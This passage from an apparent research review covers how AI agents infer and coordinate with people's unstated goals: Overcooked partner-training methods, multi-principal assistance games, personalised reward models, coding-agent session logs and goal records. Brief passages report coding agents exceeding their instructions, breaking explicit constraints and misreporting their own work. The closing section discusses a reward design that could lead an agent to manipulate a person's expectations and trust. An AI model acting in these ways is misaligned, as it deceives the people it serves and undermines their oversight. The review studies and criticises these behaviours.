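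Kang and colleagues create variety by making some places costly for the partner. They choose a state $\tilde{s}$, such as standing on a particular tile, and subtract a penalty $\alpha$ from the partner's reward $R$ whenever the next state $s'$ is that one:

$$\tilde{R} = R - \alpha \cdot \mathbb{1}[s' = \tilde{s}]$$

In practice the penalty also applies near the blocked state and grows as the partner gets closer. The partner is still trained to deliver soup, so it learns a detour. It becomes competent but has an unusual habit, whereas a partner that acts at random is unreliable. Blocking the only source of dishes would make the partner useless, so the method estimates $\Delta V$, the amount by which blocking each state would lower the achievable score, and picks states with probability proportional to $e^{-\beta \Delta V}$. The method starts with $\beta$ at zero, which makes every state equally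 likely to be picked, and raises it to 1 during training.

The main agent splits its practice equally between copies of itself and these partners, and never learns which state is blocked. In the Counter Circuit layout, removing the copies from training lowered its score with new partners from 168 to 69, and removing the other partners instead lowered it to 38.

Forty people then played one-minute games with seven agents in five layouts, without knowing which agent was which. The state-blocking agent earned the highest average score in all five. It also had the fewest collisions per delivery and the best ratings for coordination. This is good evidence that the method transfers to new people, but only in familiar kitchens, because Kang and colleagues trained the agent in each test layout and tuned the penalty for each one.

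### New partners in new kitchens

Varying the kitchen can also discourage private conventions, because a habit of going clockwise is useless in a kitchen without a loop. In an earlier method, cross-environment cooperation, an agent practises with copies of itself in many computer-generated kitchens, which also makes it better at working with strangers. Zhang and colleagues combine varied kitchens with varied partners in a method they call Cross-Environment Co-Play. It has two stages:

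1. Several partner agents each learn by self-play across a range of generated kitchens, in which the onions, pots and serving counters are in different places. The researchers keep early, middle and late versions of six of these agents as practice partners, and reserve two more agents for testing.
2. A new agent, the cooperator, trains with these partners across the same range of kitchens. The partners no longer learn, so the cooperator has to adapt to them.

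The cooperator also has to predict the next state of the game from what it has seen so far and its own next action. To predict that a pot will gain an onion that the cooperator isn't holding, it has to anticipate its partner. The full objective is

$$\max_a\ \mathbb{E}_{i,k}\left[S(a, b_i, k)\right] - \lambda L$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the practice partners $b_i$ and the kitchens $k$, $L$ measures the prediction error and $\lambda$ sets how much that error counts. Without the prediction task, cooperators worked clearly less well with one another.

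The most informative test is a foraging game, because it separates the effect of a new partner from that of a new environment. Two agents move on a grid with two sites and earn a reward only while both stand on the same site. Every method did well with familiar partners and familiar sites. Self-play and fictitious co-play failed when the sites moved. Cross-environment cooperation handled new sites but did worse with new partners, and when both were new it scored only about half as much as Cross-Environment Co-Play. So varied environments alone did not prevent agents from forming private conventions in this game.

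In Overcooked, the cooperator did not train on the five standard layouts, while rival methods that can learn only one layout at a time trained directly on them. The cooperator still scored highest on average when it played with separately trained agents. It also beat the cross-environment cooperation method on 100 other new layouts, where the single-layout methods failed.

Seventy-three people then played in one of two kitchens, Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit, with one short game with each of six agents. They scored significantly more with the cooperator than with any other agent. They also rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating, and said it got in their way less. The result is more impressive because the cooperator, unlike four of the five other agents, had not trained in these kitchens.

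This experiment therefore tests the cooperator with a new person and a new environment at the same time. The new environments were rearrangements of the same kitchen, with the same recipe and scoring, so the experiment doesn't show that the cooperator could learn a different task.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the cooperator's internal state reflected how skilled its partner was, more accurately as the game went on, and that this affected its behaviour. In one situation, it put an onion in the nearest pot if the partner was skilled and likely to add the rest. With a weak partner, it walked to a fuller pot to make sure that at least one soup got started. However, they acknowledge that the cooperator represents its partner's general skill, not what a particular partner intends to do.

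### When the partner changes in the middle of a game

An agent that correctly identifies its partner's style can still fail if it becomes too sure of that identification. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) describes TALENTS, an agent that groups recorded play by partner type and learns a good response to each type. During a game, it predicts what each type would do next and compares the predictions with what the partner does.

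Each of the $K$ types has a weight. After every move, the agent multiplies a type's weight by $e^{-\eta \ell}$, where $\ell$ is the prediction error for that type and $\eta$ is a learning rate, then rescales the weights to sum to one. With $\eta = 1$ this is Bayes' rule. The agent then moves a small share $\alpha$ of the total weight back to all the types equally:

$$w_c \leftarrow (1 - \alpha)\,\tilde{w}_c + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

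Here $\tilde{w}_c$ is the weight of type $c$ before sharing. This last step stops any type's weight from shrinking towards zero. Suppose there are two types, one that fetches onions and one that serves soup, and every move is twice as likely under the partner's true type as under the other. After 100 moves by a fetcher, Bayes' rule alone gives odds of $2^{100}$ to 1 that the partner is a fetcher. If a server then takes over, the agent needs another 100 moves to get back to even odds. With sharing and $\alpha$ at 2%, the agent favours the server type after six moves.

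The researchers tested this by swapping one simulated partner for another halfway through a game. An otherwise identical agent without the sharing step did not adjust its belief to the new partner, and its score fell in the second half. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report of the same research, attributes this to an "irrecoverably strong bias" towards the first partner. The agents that infer $w$ in the search task would face the same risk if a new soldier took over, because the usual Bayesian update assumes all the evidence is about the same person.

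In a study with 119 people, teams with TALENTS scored significantly higher than teams with two rival agents in a version of Overcooked with two recipes and time limits on orders. Its recovery when partners change has been shown only in simulation, because the human partners did not change in a controlled way. TALENTS can adapt only to strategies similar to those in its training data. In simulation it did poorly in Forced Coordination, a layout with a strict division of labour, perhaps because it trained with so many ineffective partners that it rarely practised the whole task.

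### Teams of three

When a second person joins a human-agent team, the two people also coordinate with each other. Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, argue that training the agent with varied partners is then not enough. An agent that has learned to cope with any partner may never help the team find a good way of working, so their method tries to steer the team towards one.

It first trains five teams of agents. Besides the score, each agent earns an influence bonus if its action makes a teammate more likely to follow up with something useful within four steps. In Pipeline, a three-agent kitchen where ingredients pass along a line, the average score was 156 with this bonus and 105 without any bonus. Rewarding every handoff of an ingredient instead gave an average of 48, and some of the agents trained this way just kept passing things back and forth.

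The method then trains a predictor to recognise which of the five teams the current play most resembles. If $p_t(m)$ is the resemblance to team $m$ at time $t$, and $S(m)$ is that team's quality on a scale from 0 to 1, the estimated quality of the current play is

$$Q_t = \sum_m p_t(m)\, S(m)$$

The final agent earns a bonus during training whenever $Q$ rises over the next ten steps. Suppose there were only two teams, with qualities 1 and 0.2. If the resemblance to the better team rose from 30% to 60%, $Q$ would rise from 0.44 to 0.68.

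In the human study, ten people each played with an agent, and another twenty played in pairs with an agent. Players weren't allowed to talk, and the game waited for everyone's move, so the agents couldn't win by being quick. Sheng and Paleja compared their agent with two other agents in three kitchens and at both team sizes, for a total of twelve comparisons. Their agent scored significantly higher in four of them, two with single players in Pipeline (251 points, against 217 and 174) and two with pairs in Forced Coordination (479, against 435 and 423). With only ten people or pairs in each comparison, the study could easily have missed smaller differences.

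These results show that the method can work with either one person or two. They probably don't show that a trained agent would still work well if its team grew, because Sheng and Paleja appear to have trained separate agents for each team size. The four agents in the state-blocking study also trained as a group of four.

The agent steers people towards patterns that scored well among machines, but people might prefer to work in other ways. Sheng and Paleja warn that such an agent could disrupt coordination between human teammates, and that the method doesn't guarantee alignment with individual preferences. In the groups of three, people still trusted each other more than they trusted any of the agents.

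### Everyone already wants soup

In all these games, the players know the common goal from the start. The agent may have to guess which way its partner will walk, which pot they will use or which site they are heading for, but these are implicit goals only in the narrow sense of unstated subgoals. The agent never has to find out whether its partner would accept fewer soups in exchange for less running about, or cares more about one recipe than another. It can succeed by predicting movements and judging skill, as Cross-Environment Co-Play seems to, without representing its partner's priorities. The human studies are therefore good evidence that coordination transfers, but provide little evidence about whether goal inference does.

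*CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to closing this gap. The researchers gave each simulated partner a hidden reward function that adds points for some events and deducts them for others. One partner dislikes picking up dishes, another likes to stay put and a third likes to keep moving. They trained one agent to respond as well as possible to each of 36 such partners. CooT then learned to imitate these responses from recordings of up to five earlier games with the same partner, so it can adapt to a new partner just by observing a few games.

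With unseen partners, CooT achieved 57% of the score that an agent trained for that partner would get, compared with 44% for the best established method in the main comparison. It improved over roughly the first 15 games with a partner. When one partner replaced another, it took one to six games to recover. In a study with 36 people, it earned the highest average score of four agents, and half the participants named it the best partner.

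However, the score counts only soups, not the partner's hidden reward. If a partner dislikes dishes, the agent should fetch them itself, which both pleases the partner and produces more soup. If the two aims conflicted, an agent could ignore the partner's wishes and still score well. The new partners' hidden rewards also used the same kinds of event as those in training. This is like meeting a soldier with an unfamiliar $w$, which is easier than meeting one who cares about something the agent has never considered.

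| Agent | New person | New goal | New environment | New team size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State blocking | Yes | No | No | No |
| Cross-Environment Co-Play | Yes | No | Yes, with the same recipe | No |
| TALENTS | Yes | No | No | No |
| Influence-based steering | Yes | No | No | Probably not |
| CooT | Yes | In part, with simulated partners | No | No |

None of these studies compared any two of the five agents, so nobody knows which is best even at the kind of transfer they have in common. AssistanceZero is still the best evidence from a team task with real people whose goals were hidden, because its assistant had to infer a blueprint that only the person could see.

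### Preference models for people they have never met

Research on language models offers more direct tests. A reward model learns from people's choices to give higher scores to responses they prefer. Most reward models pool everyone's choices, and *PerSPL* (2026) points out that pooling hides systematic disagreement. In the search team, for example, suppose half of all soldiers have a $w$ of 0.5 and half have a $w$ of 0.8, with an injury and a delay equally severe. The first group never wants to wait unless a gunman is certain to be there, and the second wants to wait whenever the threat is above 25%. An agent using the pooled weight of 0.65 would recommend waiting whenever the threat is above 54%, so it would give one group or the other bad advice at every house with a threat above 25%.

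A personalised model avoids this but has far less data about each person. One solution is to learn what people have in common from many users and leave only a few numbers to estimate for each new one. In *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026), everyone's reward is a different mixture of the same basic reward functions:

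$$r_u(x, y) = \mathbf{w}_u \cdot \boldsymbol{\phi}(x, y)$$

Here $x$ is a request, $y$ a response, $\boldsymbol{\phi}$ the shared functions and $\mathbf{w}_u$ the weights of user $u$. For a new user, the model keeps $\boldsymbol{\phi}$ fixed and estimates the weights from a few examples. The model has the same form as the soldier's reward function, where health and time are the shared functions.

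A fair test has to keep some people out of training altogether. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) splits users into two halves and trains the shared part of the model on one half. It then gives the model a few choices from each person in the other half and tests it on their other choices. It uses two datasets from real people, one with 1,287 users and about six conversations per user, and the other with 40 users and about 3,750 labelled comparisons per user. The first is closer to what an agent would know about a new teammate.

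Results for people with little history are modest. *P-GenRM* (2026) reports an average rank correlation of 0.638 between its model's ranking and the correct one, compared with 0.619 for a general language model almost thirty times as large. The new model is much cheaper to run, but its lead in accuracy is tiny. The scores for the three subject areas are all values that a ranking of six items can produce, where the smallest step is 0.057. If the test did rank six items, the whole lead amounts to one such step in one area.

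*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) also suggests that models have trouble identifying what an individual wants. The best model it tested did not exceed 76% accuracy in any of the three subject areas, although near-perfect accuracy was possible. Larger models were not reliably better, since one model with 7 billion parameters beat a version with 20 billion in all three areas.

*PersRM-R1* (2025) instead tests a new kind of task. A model judged which texts suit a person's preferences in genres absent from its training, and it was right 92.3% of the time. This is encouraging, but the test used different data from the one on new people, so the higher figure doesn't mean that new genres are easier than new people.

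Many tests of personalised models also rely on invented users. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) uses three common benchmarks. Two construct preferences along a few dimensions of quality, and the third simulates people by combining existing reward models. A method that assumes everyone's preferences are a weighted mixture has an advantage when the designers made the users that way.

Even with real users, these tests are easier than teamwork because users say which of two responses they prefer. A teammate may reveal their priorities only through their actions, and may change those actions in response to the agent. The models also always perform the same task, judging text. The tests show that an agent can learn something about a stranger's preferences from a few explicit choices, but not yet that it could do so from a stranger's behaviour in an unfamiliar job.

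### Whose goal, when teammates disagree?

People on a larger team may also have conflicting goals, which better inference can't resolve. Both members of each pair in Sheng and Paleja's study wanted points, but two soldiers may have different priorities. *MPAC* (2026) defines a principal as someone on whose behalf an agent acts and to whom it is accountable. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) observes that language models usually learn to serve a single principal. The interfaces it evaluates put everyone's messages into a single user role, with labels to show who wrote what, even though an action that helps some users may harm others.

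In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) extend assistance games to a robot that assists several people, each of whom may have a different reward function. In the version they analyse most closely, the people act first, showing what they want, and the robot then tries to maximise the sum of their rewards.

People now have a reason to exaggerate. Suppose a hurried soldier has a $w$ of 0.6 and a cautious one has a $w$ of 0.8. The hurried soldier wants to wait for the armoured robot when the threat is above 67%, and the cautious one when it is above 25%. To maximise the sum, the agent uses the average weight, 0.7, and recommends waiting above 43%. If the cautious soldier behaves as if their $w$ were 1, the average rises to 0.8, and the agent recommends waiting above 25%, as the cautious soldier wants. The hurried soldier can exaggerate in the other direction.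 This incentive can't arise in an ordinary assistance game, because the human and the robot want the same thing.

No rule removes the problem entirely. Gibbard's theorem, from voting theory, implies that almost any way of making a joint decision among three or more outcomes either lets one person dictate the result or sometimes rewards people for acting strategically. But exaggerating can also hurt the person who does it. To look more cautious than they are, the soldier has to wait at houses they would rather enter. At a house with a 10% threat, waiting is a loss of 2 by the soldier's own weights and going in is a loss of 0.8 on average, so pretending loses them 1.2. If the pretence later gets them a wait at a house with a 35% threat, they lose 2 instead of an average of 2.8, a gain of 0.8. They come out ahead only if they influence more than three such later decisions for every two times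 they pretend.

In a second paper, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) turn this into a condition. If people earn a large enough share of the total reward through their own work, that work reveals their preferences straightforwardly. They call such a game collegial. The condition suits teams in which everyone does a substantial part of the job and the agent helps with the rest. It fits poorly if the agent does most of the work, because a little pretence by people at the start could then influence much of what the agent does later.

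Even if everyone is honest, the agent still needs a rule for combining what they want. Simply adding up their rewards assumes that a unit of loss to the hurried soldier equals a unit of loss to the cautious one. The agent can't confirm this from behaviour, since doubling all of one person's rewards wouldn't change what they do. If the agent counted the hurried soldier's losses three times, the combined weight would be 0.65, and it would recommend waiting only above 54%.

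Another rule is to protect whoever would lose most. The two rules can disagree even when the agent knows both weights exactly, as they do at a house with a 45% threat:

| Advice | Hurried soldier's loss | Cautious soldier's loss | Sum | Larger loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the armoured robot | 4.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Go straight in | 2.7 | 3.6 | 6.3 | 3.6 |

The lowest sum favours waiting, and the smallest worst loss favours going in. More observation of the soldiers wouldn't settle which rule is right.

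Someone also has to decide who belongs in the table. The town's residents have a stake in how long the search takes, but the agent doesn't work for them. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review, notes that an agent's developer, the organisation that deploys it, its operator and its user may all have a claim on its behaviour, and that choosing between them is a normative decision about whose interests take precedence.

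An agent can at least report the conflict for someone else to resolve. This works in a squad, where the commander can tell the agent which soldier's priorities to follow. *MPAC* considers the harder case in which independent people or organisations each have their own agent and no single person has the authority to decide. Unless such a group agrees on a procedure beforehand, the system will combine its members' preferences using whatever rule the designers built in.

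## Evidence from real work and from change over time

Most of the evidence on whether agents can work out unstated goals comes from games, simulations and laboratory tasks. Two reviews show how rarely researchers have studied teams doing their own work. McKinlay and colleagues coded 85 of their 172 papers in full and found that most authors evaluated their methods with simulations or mathematical proofs. They usually invented a new scenario or reused one of their own, which makes the methods hard to compare. Some scenarios had an obvious right answer, such as one where an agent has to learn to put rubbish in a bin instead of throwing it in another agent's path. Few studies involved people, and most of those only modelled what people wanted, without checking whether a working system then respected it. The search ended in November 2023, so the review misses the recent work on language-model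 agents.

All 133 studies in the review by Wang and colleagues had human participants, but they leave a similar gap because experimenters typically give everyone a clear overall goal in brief instructions and rarely evaluate whether the members agree on the team's mission and values. Technical research on alignment doesn't fill this gap, because it mostly concerns people in general rather than the members of a particular team. Some of the studies took place in real settings, but Wang and colleagues found that these rarely assessed whether the teams could adapt to different conditions.

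### What session logs show

Software development has some of the best records of real work with agents, because some developers publish their conversations with coding agents. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 projects for breakdowns, defined as misunderstandings or failures that led the developer to object or correct the agent. A language model extracted possible breakdowns, and a second pass discarded nearly half of them for lack of evidence, leaving 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine. The language model also labelled the causes of each breakdown. A breakdown can have several, so the shares below add up to more than 100%.

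| Cause of the breakdown | All sessions | Code editors | Command-line tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent failed to follow a clear instruction | 36% | 30% | 49% |
| The instruction was vague, incomplete or inconsistent | 15% | 18% | 11% |
| The agent acted before learning enough about the project | 11% | 12% | 10% |
| The agent did more than the developer had asked | 9% | 11% | 7% |
| The agent lost track of something said earlier | 4% | 4% | 4% |
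| The agent's default habits overrode an explicit constraint | 2% | 3% | 2% |
| The log didn't show the cause | 27% | 29% | 23% |

When an instruction left a gap, the agent often filled it with a plausible guess. One developer asked for pagination, meaning links from page to page, and got a page that scrolls forever. Among the breakdowns that developers complained about, agents misread what the developer wanted in 27%, and in 44% of those cases the request had left something important open. Ignored instructions were more common than missing ones, with agents violating an explicit constraint in 38% of breakdowns.

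Gaps in instructions are much more common than complaints about them. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, had annotators read 100 sessions from *SWE-chat*, a public collection of coding sessions that also supplied part of Tang and colleagues' data. In 56% of the sessions, the first instruction left out a requirement that later proved necessary. The 15% figure is a share of breakdowns rather than sessions, so the two findings are compatible. A developer can often fill a gap in the next message before it causes trouble.

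The annotators also judged that an agent could have inferred 52% of the useful later requirements from the project, its own results or the earlier conversation. That figure is probably too high, because a requirement looks easier to infer after reading the message that states it. The 56% may also include requirements that developers thought of only after seeing a first version. Those requirements are closer to the goals Jo and colleagues describe, which people form as they go, than to the goal of the tourist who always wanted to see the city centre.

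Evidence from outside coding is sparser. *Morae* (2025) describes an agent that operates software on a person's behalf. Of the requests it carried out inaccurately, 182 involved ambiguity. In 107 of these, the request was underspecified, such as a request for the "best chocolate" that didn't say what made one better than another. In the other 75, several options fitted the request and the person hadn't stated a preference. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) compared the first and last versions of questions that three junior researchers put to a research agent over two weeks. The researchers commonly left out the scope, the right terminology and their preferences for the answer. The study used only conversations in which they had reworded a question, so it can't show how often people omit these details.

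### What the logs cannot show about cause

The rate of trouble depends heavily on how researchers count it. Tang and colleagues cite *SWE-chat*'s finding that users pushed back in 41% of turns, but they found only about one breakdown per 20 user messages in command-line tools and one per eight in code editors. They counted a breakdown only when there was evidence of a specific failure, and one failure can provoke several objections.

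Logs also miss problems that developers don't complain about, such as when they fix the code themselves or give up. Only 44% of the code that agents wrote in *SWE-chat* survived into the developers' final commits. Some of the rest was presumably abandoned and some must have been ordinary rewriting, but the survival rate doesn't show how much of the loss resulted from misunderstandings. Developers who realise they forgot to mention something may also just add it without objecting, so the logs probably undercount unstated requirements as a source of extra work.

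The labels for causes are uncertain too. The language model's labels matched the labels the two experts agreed on 72% of the time, and the experts had matched each other only 65% of the time. If every breakdown with an unknown cause had come from an incomplete instruction, the share with that cause would be 42% instead of 15%. The developers chose to publish their logs, so they may differ from people working on private company projects. Because nobody varied the instructions, we can't tell from the logs whether a fuller one would have prevented any particular breakdown.

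*AM-Bench* (2026) gave agents tasks in which some information was missing or ambiguous. When the goal was unclear or incomplete, the completion rate was 57 percentage points lower than with full instructions, partly because some agents stopped to ask. When a constraint was unclear or missing, completion fell by only 2 points, but compliance with the constraints fell by 73. An agent that doesn't know about a constraint therefore tends to deliver work that looks finished but may break that constraint.

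Liu and colleagues give the example of a shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The owner asks an agent to make it retry the payment, but the logs show that most of these payments had gone through and only the confirmation was lost. An agent that follows the instruction literally will charge customers twice, and the owner won't find out until customers complain. In their benchmark, which uses a simulated user, success rates for eight leading models fell by 53 to 67 percentage points when the agent got a partial instruction like this instead of a full specification.

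The usual division of labour leaves plenty of room for such gaps. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent and found that people typically decide what to do, while the agent makes most decisions about how to do it. Many unstated requirements, such as charging each customer only once, are about how the work is done.

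### A shared record of goals

In current office software, an agent may see someone's files and messages but usually not why they are doing a task. A good summary of a report, for example, depends on whether the reader is preparing for a meeting, drafting a proposal or joining a new project. *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration* (Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) proposes a lasting record of goals, called a goal layer, that both people and agents can use. The person states some of the goals, the system infers others from their work, and both keep the record up to date.

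Each entry records up to seven details about a goal: the outcome, who is responsible, who else is involved, when and where the work happens, why it matters and how to do it. The "why" links the goal to the broader goals it serves, and the "how" links it to smaller steps, so the entries form a network. The record also shows whether the person or the system wrote each part, how that part has changed, and whether the goal is still active. For each request, the agent would look up only the relevant goals. If those goals substantially changed its plan, it would show the person which ones it had relied on and what it had assumed.

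Molinaro and colleagues cite research that supports combining what people state with what an agent infers. People asked to list their objectives often omit some that they later recognise as important, so suggestions from an agent could help. But in another study, people were less likely to act on goals written by an AI than on goals they had set themselves, even when the AI's goals were equally relevant and better formulated. The agent should therefore suggest goals and let the person decide whether to adopt them.

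The layer has three main costs, all of which the proposal acknowledges:

- **Privacy.** The record would gather scattered information about what someone is trying to achieve, which an employer could use to monitor them. Molinaro and colleagues want limits on who can see each goal. Even with limits, employees who suspect that a manager is reading may record the goals they are supposed to have, which would make the record less useful to the agent.
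- **Effort.** Goals go out of date quickly. Asking people to confirm every change would be a burden, but updating the record without asking lets errors build up. The system also has to infer future aims from past documents and meetings.
- **False precision.** Exploratory work often needs vague goals, and a structured form encourages people to fill in details they haven't settled. An agent may also treat a recorded guess as fact. In Ning and colleagues' phone tasks, for example, one model asked for fewer of the details it needed when it had its owner's full record.

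The logs suggest that the benefits would be limited too. A record of goals can't stop an agent from ignoring instructions it already has, which was the most common cause of breakdowns. Molinaro and colleagues describe the layer as infrastructure for alignment, not a solution to it. If agents could infer about half of the missing requirements from the project, having them read it more carefully would be a better remedy for that half.

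The case for the layer is strongest for purposes that only the person knows. A short private list of goals that the person has written or confirmed, with any guesses marked, would probably provide much of the benefit with fewer drawbacks. The paper reports no trial of the layer, so this judgement is based only on its design.

### Checking an agent before work starts

Metzger (2026), in *Measuring Human-AI Alignment as an Early Indicator for Effective Collaboration*, proposes that software teams check for misalignment in an agent's specification, prompts and constraints before the agent does anything, whereas measuring how well they collaborate with it requires watching them work. The team would check, for instance, whether these documents make clear what information the agent needs, which tasks are its responsibility, and when it may act alone or must consult someone. They would also use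 measures from software architecture to judge whether the agent's job is too broad or too narrow.

This is a research agenda, and the measures don't exist yet. Metzger plans to develop them, test whether different raters give the same scores, and compare those scores with what happens once the agent starts work. That comparison matters most, because an agent may not follow even an excellent specification. A team could use the check to discover that nobody has told the agent when to ask for permission. The team is less likely to catch a requirement it takes for granted, since it would have to think of the requirement to include it in the check.

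### Why alignment can decay

An agent that starts out well aligned may become misaligned as people's priorities change. McKinlay and colleagues distinguish three timescales for this change. The context can change between one decision and the next, as when a care robot leaves a patient's room and meets a relative in the corridor. People's goals change more slowly. Someone who used social media for entertainment may decide to protect their mental health instead. A recommender that keeps serving them entertaining posts is then misaligned, even though it hasn't changed. Society's values usually shift over years to centuries. People still value honour, for example, but no longer defend it by duelling.

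The agent can change as well. The conceptual paper *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) lists four ways this can happen: updates to the underlying model, new system prompts, access to new tools, and accumulated memory. The user may not notice any of these. Wang and colleagues cite research in which updates that made an AI more accurate could still harm the team's performance, because people learn where an agent is reliable and an update can make that knowledge wrong.

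People and agents also adapt to each other. Lou and colleagues argue that repeated interaction can amplify misunderstandings when each side keeps revising its picture of the other, although theories of teamwork usually assume that it corrects them. They offer no data, but the search task shows how this could happen. In the earlier example, the agent thinks the soldier's weight on health is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7, and it recommends going straight in at houses with a 50% threat. The soldier's weight is really 0.7, but they trust the agent so much that they follow its advice 94% of the time. If the agent ignores this trust and treats each acceptance as if the soldier had decided without its advice, three acceptances in a row make it 95% sure that the weight is 0.3. It then has even more reason to recommend going straight in, and the soldier will probably keep agreeing.

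An agent can avoid this error by taking trust into account, as Bhat and Shi's agent does. It could also keep a small probability on every possible weight, as TALENTS does with types of partner, so that it can recover quickly if the soldier's priorities change. Neither method helps if a model update changes how the agent itself uses the estimate.

Tang and colleagues found that breakdowns per user message became less frequent between February 2025 and April 2026. Better agents may explain part of this decline, but so may the growing use of command-line tools, which have fewer breakdowns per message. A growing share of the remaining breakdowns involved agents violating explicit constraints or misreporting their own work. The share in which an agent misread the developer's intent showed no significant trend within either kind of tool.

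A session was also more likely to contain a breakdown if the previous session on the same project had one (52% versus 34%). An uncorrected misunderstanding could cause this, but so could a difficult project or a developer who complains a lot. The data record complaints rather than priorities, so to show that alignment had decayed, researchers would have to measure the same person's priorities repeatedly and compare them each time with what the agent was pursuing.

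### When the agent also shapes the person

*Coadaptive Value Alignment* (Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues, 2026) proposes an agent that chooses its actions partly by how they may change the person it works with. The agent would estimate the person's trust, expectations and comfort from cues such as words, gaze and posture, and predict how each action would affect all three. For example, a robot that detects a drop in trust might slow down or explain its movements, even though this delays the task.

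In their model, the agent's reward has two parts:

$$R(e, p, a) = \langle r_{\text{task}}(e, a),\; r_{\text{sat}}(e, p, a) \rangle$$

Here $e$ is the state of the task, $p$ is the person's state of mind and $a$ is the agent's action. The first part rewards progress on the task and the second rewards the person's satisfaction. Because the agent's actions affect $p$, the agent can increase its reward by changing how the person feels about its work, without doing the work any better.

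Tsoi and colleagues acknowledge that an agent able to improve someone's state of mind can use the same ability to manipulate them, a problem they call influential inseparability. They argue that agents influence people anyway, and that designers can limit this influence only if they model it. They suggest capping how fast an agent may change someone's trust, or penalising it for reducing the person's autonomy, but they haven't built either safeguard.

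The paper's only experiment is a small study in which students were told to steer a four-legged robot either competently or incompetently. Observers who didn't know the instructions could largely tell the difference (the correlation between instructed and perceived competence was 0.69). This shows that a robot's behaviour affects what people think of it, which is unsurprising. Because people were steering the robot, the study doesn't show that an agent could estimate anyone's state of mind or influence it responsibly.

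The reply is right that ignoring influence doesn't remove it, but the proposed reward also gives the agent a motive to manipulate. Tsoi and colleagues note that satisfaction depends on expectations, and that an agent might sometimes aim to exceed low ones. An agent that can also shape expectations could deliberately keep them low. A cap on the speed of change wouldn't prevent this, because small changes add up over months. Measuring perceived value alignment wouldn't reveal the manipulation either, since the person would be pleased with the agent.

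A safer version would reward the agent for making people's expectations accurate, an option Tsoi and colleagues mention, and would require it to influence people openly. The robot that explains its movements would meet this standard, but the implicit guidance agent in the maze would not, because participants mostly didn't notice it steering them.

Even this version leaves a hard case, in which the person's priorities change. Suppose that after months with the agent, the soldier's weight on health has fallen from 0.7 to 0.5. The soldier may have learned from accurate reports that injuries are less serious than they had feared, or the agent may have encouraged boldness because bold soldiers are easier to satisfy. An agent that estimates $w$ from the soldier's choices would get the same number either way. With a dated record of the soldier's goals and the agent's advice, someone other than the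 agent could at least see what came before the change and judge whether the soldier would endorse it.
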